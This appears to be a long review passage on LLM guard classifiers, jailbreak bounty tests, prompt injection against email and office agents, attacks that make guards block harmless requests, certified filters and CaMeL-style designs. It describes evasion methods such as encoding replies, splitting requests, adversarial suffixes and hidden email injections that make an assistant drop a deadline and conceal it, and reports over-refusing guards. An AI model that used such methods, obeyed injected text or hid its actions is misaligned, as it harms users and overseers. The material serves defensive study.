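Lowering a threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, which make up nearly all traffic.

An input guard has to predict the reply from the user's message. An output guard checks the actual reply, but may misinterpret it without the question. For example, if a pupil tells a homework assistant to write every number as a fruit, "two apples and a pear" looks harmless to an output guard, even though it is the answer to the exercise. An exchange guard checks the message and reply together, so it is more likely to detect the code.

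### The case for a narrow classifier, and against

A chat model has to help with thousands of subjects and refuse a few requests, and Bai and colleagues found that these two aims conflict in training. A guard model only has to recognise the forbidden subjects. It also returns a verdict instead of an answer, so an attacker who fools it gains nothing unless the main model also complies.

Disguising a request and its reply to get past a guard can make the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks that do this by using them to ask Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the guard may therefore still receive incorrect instructions. But the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that someone could find a disguise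 that reduces accuracy less.

A guard is also a neural network, usually a language model with some extra training. Attackers can therefore search for its mistakes just as they would for a chat model's, and Nasr and colleagues broke several detectors this way.

Specialised training doesn't always produce a better guard either. Google made its ShieldGemma guard by fine-tuning a Gemma 2 model, but McKenzie and colleagues found that the underlying model, given instructions and a few examples, did better overall against three standard attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with Anthropic's models in *Constitutional Classifiers*, where fine-tuned guards beat a larger model given only instructions and examples. The training data probably matters more than whether a guard is specialised.

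Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This matters because guards are usually smaller and faster than the models they protect, since running a second large model on every message would be expensive. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes little work to write but a fixed amount of computation to open. If an attacker hides a request inside one, the main model can do enough computation to open it, but the filter can't.

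The proof depends on widely used cryptographic assumptions and on a model built to solve cryptographic puzzles, which Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. The proof therefore rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but not a good filter for a particular chat model in use. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so it does not apply to guards that read internal activations.

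### Ten public guards on old and new prompts

Downloadable guards can do very well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or ordinary business. For five of the guards, the table shows the share of prompts each classified correctly and the share of all harmless prompts each allowed.

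| Guard | Developer | Public prompts | New prompts | Change in points | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Alibaba | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | Allen AI | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | IBM | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26.2 | 97.3% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | IBM | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 | 65.7% |

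Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, but its score fell the most on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's score fell the least, and Young suggests that it may be a better choice where new attacks are likely. But its score had little room to fall, since random guessing would score about 50% on either set. It wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Of the harmful prompts, it correctly flagged 49.9% and called 12.5% safe. It apparently gave no usable verdict on the remaining 38%, so its value depends heavily on whether the system blocks messages in those cases.

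Harmless prompts also distort the comparison, because the public set had about 500 of them and the new set only 10. A guard that allows almost everything gets these right, so it scores higher on the public set even if it is no better at catching attacks there. For example, Llama Guard 3's totals imply that it caught 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so its 26-point fall may not reflect any loss of ability. Qwen3Guard's fall is real, because by the same calculation it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29–36% of the harmful new ones.

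Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts, or fitted too closely to their style, but the study can't prove either. The new prompts may also be harder. In one of them, the user claims to work for a supplier and asks how to access the supplier database. Either a fraudster or a real supplier might ask that, and a guard that reads only the message has no way to distinguish them. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and its prompts were written in styles that seemed likely to succeed.

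Two guards sometimes answered the prompt like a chat assistant instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained harmful material, including disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people. Young identified the chat-style answers with software that looked for long, conversational responses, and checked only a sample by hand. A system that reads only the guard's verdict would discard such an answer, but one that shows or stores the full output could pass it on. The guards probably responded this way because both started out as general assistants, which supports the objection that a guard shares the weaknesses of a chat model.

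### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about testing its guards than most developers. Sharma and colleagues describe the first version, which protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built it in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
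2. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for every category on the list.
3. Software varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invented further attacks. The team also added harmless text from other sources, to reduce false alarms.
4. They fine-tuned one language model on this material to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

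If a new danger emerges, the developers can change the list and generate new training data, without waiting for real attacks.

The output classifier has to work while the main model is still writing, because users see a reply as it appears. Let $y$ be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $t_{1:k}$ be its first $k$ tokens. For a reply of $T$ tokens, the training minimises

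$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:k})\big).$$

The sum penalises the classifier at every token for predicting the final label wrongly. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, continues to train it to predict text. In use, the system cuts off the reply as soon as the predicted probability of harm passes the threshold.

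The team mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which would let someone without expertise get through a long process one question at a time. Suppose a process has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. The chance of getting all ten is about 0.6% ($0.6^{10}$), whereas a universal jailbreak would supply nearly all of them. Assuming independence favours the defence, since an attacker who fails at one step can try again.

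For the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted figure of more than 3,000 hours comes from this estimate. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half as much detail as an unprotected model gave. When the answers had to be similarly detailed to the unprotected model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all of that person's reports.

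However, that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable in practice. The better-known figures come from a later version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 in 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The later version covered only chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this version.

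The classifiers added far more protection than the model's own training. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts on several versions of the system. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on a model with it. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The rates were low even without protection because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the guard.

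A week-long public challenge followed in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants got answers to all eight questions in the last two days. One had found a universal jailbreak, and another had found one that was borderline universal.

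Anthropic replied that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether the answers they got from the model were good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. Both points are fair, but the second is about Anthropic's monitoring of its users, not the robustness of the classifiers.

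### The second generation

In further tests, attackers got past the original design by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the main model reply in code. Cunningham and colleagues made three changes in response.

First, they replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This took 50% more compute to run.

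They then put a cheaper classifier in front to save money. It checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$ and a share $e$ of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

$$c_1+e\,c_2.$$

The cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. The average cost per exchange was therefore about 43% of the cost of using the expensive classifier alone. The cheap classifier can be overcautious because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

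Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's own activations. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe's estimate of the probability of harm is

$$\sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t+b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training and $\sigma$ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply. Because the main model has already computed its activations, the probe adds almost no cost. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it would take about one twenty-thousandth as much computation per token as even a small separate guard.

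In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with the exchange classifier's. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
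|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The extra computation has clearly fallen, from 23.7% for the first version to roughly 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The company also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% improvement on the original 0.38%. But the older design in the table already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before these three changes.

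The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final system in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, but they made more than three times as many attempts on the older design, where they found four. At that rate, they would find none in 198,000 attempts about a third of the time. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the vulnerabilities found would still favour the final system at least this strongly about 15% of the time. The participants, questions and rewards also varied between tests.

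Nobody in the reward programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer every question as fully as an unprotected model would. According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The programme's results therefore understated what the most capable attackers could do.

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the strongest classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, both companies have since developed specific countermeasures and are testing them with the institute. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have been closed after repeated blocked requests. They needed months to develop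 the attack, and Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people.

These are good reasons to think few people could repeat the attack today, but weaker reasons to trust the classifiers against a well-funded group, which could use many accounts. AISI advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a guard that judges each exchange separately can't detect that someone is testing it.

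### What a second guard adds

Developers often use several guards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two guards miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two guards each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), together they miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%. If they miss exactly the same attacks ($\rho = 1$), they miss 10%, so the second guard adds nothing.

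Adding a second guard can increase false alarms. If each guard blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% if they make the same mistakes and almost 2% if their mistakes are independent. The second guard that catches the most attacks missed by the first is therefore also likely to add the most false alarms.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often guards miss the same actions when they check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. Two guards based on language models each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. One of these guards did much better when paired with 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, about as few as independent errors would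 produce.

Yang converts such results into a number of independent guards. If $P$ is the share of attacks that all the guards miss and $g$ is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates, the number is

$$n=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

The two language models together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent guards, while the model and the rules were equivalent to about 2.1. Some actions are hard for any guard to recognise, which explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap between the language models, depending on how Yang measures difficulty. The models may therefore also share weaknesses of their own.

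A guard's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other guards. When Yang added a set of patterns to the rules, the rules alone missed a fifth fewer actions. But the extra patterns caught none of the actions that three of the language models together had missed.

However, nobody was attacking these guards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in one unfamiliar set.

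Cunningham and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining different kinds of guard. Combining their probe with a small classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier also agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because attackers have less control over a model's activations than over its final answer.

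Not every probe has this advantage. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around the open model Vicuna, including two probes. One probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but when an attacker knew about it and searched for fluent prompts that it would accept, it blocked none. These probes were much simpler than Anthropic's, each reading a single layer of a small model, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's would fail too.

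Most of the protection in this test came from one safeguard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. It reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards had no measurable effect. All seven together reduced the success rate to 2%, which is not clearly better than the guard model alone. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model. A system that depends on one strong layer can therefore look safer than it is.

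Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the six weaker safeguards as a group. Attacks on each safeguard separately had beaten all six on 47% of the harmful requests, but an attack on all six together succeeded on 57%. Chance may explain part of the gap. The attack involves random choices and can fail on a request in one run but succeed in another, so requiring six separate successes makes the predicted rate too low. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested the safeguards one at a time would have overestimated the combination.

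The complete system also refused more harmless prompts than tests of the separate safeguards suggested. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone, but the complete system refused 83. Some safeguards change the prompt or the reply, which can make the main model or a later safeguard refuse something it would otherwise have accepted. On another set of harmless prompts, the system refused 398 of 400.

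McKenzie and colleagues got past a layered pipeline of open-weight guards on 71% of a set of especially harmful requests, although the most effective standard attack they tried never succeeded against it. The test favoured the defence, because they set the pipeline to reject 15% of harmless requests, more than most services could accept. They also propose specific measures developers can take against such attacks.

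### Making a guard block harmless requests

An attacker can also exploit a guard model by making it mistake harmless messages for harmful ones, so that it blocks the people it is supposed to serve. Security researchers call this denial of service, and it can do serious damage if, for example, a hospital depends on the system.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, used an automated search to find short strings that make a guard model block harmless requests. Adding about 30 characters to users' prompts made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of such requests. The added text looks like a few meaningless words and contains no harmful instruction, so someone checking the prompt could easily overlook it.

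The attacker needs a way to put this text into other people's prompts. Many programs add a standard template to whatever the user types, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could alter the template through a software flaw or trick someone into installing a malicious one. The attacker also needs the guard's weights to get the 97% result. These conditions make the attack harder than an ordinary jailbreak, but an altered template could block every request from the people who use it.

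The same paper describes an attack through training data. Fine-tuning a ChatGPT model on 20 examples of refusals to harmless questions made it refuse 78% of users' requests. The attacker needs access to the fine-tuning process, either directly or by supplying a dataset that a careless developer uses.

Images may be easier to spread than altered templates. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless pictures in ways people would not notice, so that guards for images and text classified them as unsafe. An attacker could put such a picture on a photo-sharing site and wait for people to use it. The pictures triggered false alarms on four guards 78–84% of the time, even though the attacker did not know what users would write alongside them.

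Shi and colleagues assumed full access to each guard's weights, so their results apply most directly to guards that anyone can download. They warn that users who keep getting false alarms may lose trust in a guard and switch it off. An attacker could then get harmful material through without having to fool the guard.

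## From a robustness result to reliance on the model

Suppose a company wants an assistant that reads incoming email, files documents and sends replies. It has found a chat model that did well in robustness tests, and must decide whether to trust it with emails from strangers. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The model resists attacks in tests.
2. The tests resemble the attacks it will meet in use.
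3. Resistance in one role carries over to another.
4. The remaining failures are tolerable, given how often attackers can try and how much harm a success would do.
5. Someone will notice the failures and repair them.

A company that has tested the model on the exact job it will do doesn't need the third premise, but it still needs the other four.

### Tests and real attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. The models worked as agents that used software tools, edited code or operated web pages. Each participant could write one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email. Participants hijacked every model at least once, but the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5%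 against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

As with Vicuna in 2023, a low attack success rate may reflect weak attackers as much as a strong model. Insurers accept similar evidence when they approve a lock that testers could not open within a set time. But the lock stays the same after the test, while developers replace chat models within months, and the record of failed attacks starts again with each release. Dziemian and colleagues therefore plan to repeat their competition every quarter with the latest models.

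Tests can also be much easier than real attacks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. The model was among the best at resisting hijacking, and the strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against it on some of the tasks and tried them on others, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. A company that relied on the first figure would have greatly underestimated how often a determined attacker could succeed.

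The competition came closer to real conditions, and in some ways it was harder on the models than a real attack would be. Participants saw the whole conversation their text would be added to and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while someone emailing a stranger's assistant would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

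Several features of the competition lowered its success rates. Participants' experience varied widely. In most scenarios, an attack that did the damage counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. Participants chose which attempts to submit for judging, but the published rates divide the successes by all attempts. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. A skilled attacker who concentrated on one company could succeed more often than either figure suggests.

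### From one role to another

A model can resist one kind of attack and fail against another, even in the same role. When GPT-4o worked as a spam filter, injected commands almost never fooled it, but about half of the messages that an attacker reworded using GPT-4o's feedback got through. Success in a different role is even weaker evidence that a model will resist an attack than success against a different attack in the same role.

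Different roles draw on some of the same training. A model that has learned to put its operator's instructions above the text it reads should be both a better filter and a better assistant. However, the best evidence of traits carrying over from one use to another concerns weaknesses. The attacks that CAISI and its partners wrote for office tasks also worked on simulated travel, banking and messaging tasks.

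CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a similar pattern between models. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. A failure in one setting is therefore a good reason to expect failures in similar settings, but a success is a weaker reason to expect more successes.

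### How many tries an attacker gets

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest success rates in the competition.

| Independent attempts | 0.5% per attempt | 8.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
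| 50 | 22.2% | 98.8% |
| 200 | 63.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker would probably break even the most robust model in the competition within 200 attempts. To keep the chance of a successful attack over 200 attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.005%, a hundredth of that model's rate.

Real attempts are not independent, however. CAISI tried attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion cases. The likely explanation is that some attacks nearly always work and others hardly ever do, so repeating them adds little. When $p$ varies from case to case, the average chance of success can't exceed the figure that the simple formula gives for the average $p$:

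$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]\le 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k.$$

For example, an average of 0.5% could mean that half of a company's tasks have a 1% risk per attempt and the other half have none. After 200 attempts on a task chosen at random, the chance of at least one successful attack would be 43%, compared with 63% if every task had a 0.5% risk.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure can raise $p$ from one attempt to the next. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the participants as a group didn't become noticeably more effective. But they could switch freely between models and scenarios. One person who kept working on a single target might well improve, so the 63% is a useful reference point but not a forecast.

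The number of attempts, $k$, depends partly on the provider. A limit of 20 attempts a day doesn't stop a patient attacker from making 200, but it stretches them over ten days, in which someone may notice. Account bans can end the series altogether. If each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $b$, the chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}.$$

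With $p$ at 0.5% and $b$ at 5%, an attacker's chance of success is about 9%, far less than 63%. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 62%, so the value of a ban depends mostly on how hard it is to open another account.

Bans do little against the sender of a malicious email, who needs no account with the provider. The sender can also try the same text on 200 companies that use the same assistant. A text that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, so these attempts are not independent. Suppose 0.5% of such texts work, and each works either everywhere or nowhere. The average is one victim per text, as it would be with independent attempts, but one text in 200 would harm every company at once and the rest would harm none.

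Whether a risk is tolerable also depends on the stakes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows a safety standard that defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. Organisations are supposed to decide how much risk they will accept before they analyse it. A company might accept a 63% chance that someone will eventually make its assistant misfile a document, but not the same chance that someone will make it pay a false invoice.

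An average success rate such as CAISI's 57% hides this difference. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Stealing data succeeded relatively rarely but would do great harm, while making the agent run a malicious program was easy and dangerous.

### Noticing and repairing failures

In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text hidden in a fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. The assistant's log would record what it did, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

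David C advises companies to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes and every use of a tool. Software can search these logs even if people don't read them. He argues that attackers usually have to refine their text, so a series of failed actions may reveal an attack early. However, an attacker who practises on another copy of the same assistant can send the company's system only the finished version, leaving no failed attempts in the company's logs.

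Repairing a failure is also harder than blocking the text that caused it. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested resisted known attacks far better than its predecessor, but new attacks still succeeded against it. A repair also can't retrieve a customer list that the assistant has already emailed to a stranger.

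### Does a known bypass make a defence worthless?

A defence with a known bypass can still be useful against attackers who don't adapt, and many don't, because a better attack would take more effort than they think it is worth. The opposite argument is that such a defence is worthless, because a barrier must hold against anyone who wants to get past it. Nasr and colleagues come close to this view when they write that some of the defences they broke offer "no meaningful security against adaptive attacks", but that claim covers only attackers who adapt.

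Suppose a company faces 1,000 attacks a year, each of which would cost it £500, and a defence stops 99% of them. Its losses fall from £500,000 to £5,000. An expensive bypass changes this very little if few attackers pay for it and nobody publishes it.

The argument is much stronger where one success would be catastrophic. With the same defence and 1,000 attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.996% if the attacks succeed or fail independently. If a single success could release a dangerous pathogen, stopping 990 attacks would not be enough. Such a defence may still delay an attacker or give other safeguards a chance to work, but it can't justify giving the model the ability to cause that harm.

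A partial defence can increase losses if people take greater risks because of it. If the company trusted its 99% defence enough to let the assistant make payments, and each successful attack then cost £100,000, the ten remaining successes would cost £1 million. That is twice what the company would have lost with no defence and an assistant that could not make payments.

### A certificate for detecting harmful requests

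Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, which doesn't depend on how hard anyone has tried to break them. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed one called erase-and-check. A filter checks the user's message, then checks it with the last token removed, then with the last two removed, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the whole message as harmful.

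Let $h(P)$ be 1 if the filter flags a request $P$ on its own and 0 if it doesn't, and let $E(\cdot)$ be the verdict of erase-and-check. If an attacker adds a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly $P$. Therefore

$$E(P\,\Vert\,\alpha)\ge h(P)\quad\text{whenever }|\alpha|\le d.$$

The system detects at least as many harmful requests with suffixes as the filter detects without them. This holds for every suffix up to the limit, including those not yet invented, and measuring the guaranteed rate requires no attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guaranteed rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. With a version of DistilBERT trained for the purpose, it was 100% on 120 requests. When the DistilBERT filter checked only the full message, suffixes of 12 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

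The guarantee takes a lot of computation when the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the message, because the system has to check every combination of tokens that might have been added. Removing up to six tokens from a 20-token message gives 60,460 versions to check. With DistilBERT, checking took an average of about 4.6 seconds per message for up to four tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. Kumar and colleagues also describe faster variants that check only some of the versions. One detected more than 90% of harmful requests with suffixes after checking 30% of the versions, but none of these variants has the guarantee.

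Each extra version the filter checks is also another chance of a false alarm. For example, removing the last three words of the programming question "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill", which can look harmful. Kumar and colleagues report that erase-and-check mislabelled only 2–3% of harmless prompts when it guarded against suffixes. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts, on subjects such as Halloween and the life of Marie Curie, and real users ask more questions with parts that look suspicious. Even 2% would be high for a large service. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, though they had a narrower task.

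The larger weakness is that the certificate covers only attacks containing a request that the filter recognises. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, got around it by making the request look innocent and letting the suffix supply the harmful meaning. The filter flagged neither part, and the chat model gave a harmful answer. They found this workaround in less than a day, although they stress that one example is not a complete evaluation, and the defence's code was not yet public.

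Schwinn and colleagues conclude that they broke the certified claim. The inequality still holds, because $h(P)$ was 0 for the reworded request, but their example refutes the wider claim that short additions can't get harmful requests past the system. The certificate also doesn't cover additions longer than $d$, the 8% of requests that Llama 2 missed from the start, or jailbreaks that tell a story instead of adding text to a plain request. It would be little use against prompt injection either, since "approve this application" is not a harmful request. Kumar and colleagues list attacks that change the request as a subject for further work.

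### Designs that limit the damage

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, starts from the assumption that untrusted text may deceive a model. Its purpose is to limit what happens next. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information that the program needs.
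3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records the origin of each piece of information and checks a set of rules before every use of a tool.

An injected instruction can't add a step to the program, but it can change a piece of information. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send meeting minutes to the address in a client's email, an attacker might get the second model to extract a different address. The rules exist to catch this, and one might forbid the assistant to send internal documents to any address found in an outside email. But that rule would also block the honest request unless the user confirmed it, so security still makes the assistant somewhat less convenient.

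CaMeL protects actions better than it protects content. An injection could still put a false figure into a summary. Someone also has to write rules that fit the business. The design also treats the user as trusted, so it doesn't prevent jailbreaks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers multi-agent systems, where an injection stored in a database can pass from one agent to another. If an agent takes its request from another agent that has read untrusted text, its plan may no longer be safe.

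*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo test while completing a comparable share of tasks, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness as modest. Both papers rely on results from AgentDojo, and the loss would be greater for an assistant whose next step often depends on what it reads.

A sandbox, which restricts the programs and connections an agent can use, is cruder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox lets the agent send email, an injection can make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check each message separately, so the two methods work well together. Neither requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model from someone else can use both.

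A simpler rule, which David C takes from an online discussion, is that a model should have no more power than the person whose text it is reading. A company's assistant that has opened a stranger's email could do only what the company would let that stranger do, so it could summarise the email but not search the company's files for an answer. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the person who proposed the rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

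### Official guidance

British and American agencies advise organisations to plan for successful prompt injections. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends using ordinary software safeguards to restrict what a system can do, rather than relying on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. He accepts that marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, but warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

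The NCSC followed this post with interim guidance on agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things that nobody had authorised. According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, the NCSC advises organisations to decide first how much an agent needs to do without human approval, and not to rely on the safety features built into the model. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, lists sandboxing, human oversight and tight limits on access among the recommended controls. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand likewise advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

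NIST has been cautious for several years. In the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues found "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to adversarial prompting. CAISI recommends testing each system with attacks designed for it, repeating attempts where an attacker could do so, and reporting results separately for each harmful task.

NIST is still developing its guidance on securing agents. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI asked companies how they measure and improve the security of their agents, to help it write guidelines. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations whose agents go wrong. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the practices cover preparing for such incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and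 reporting what happened.
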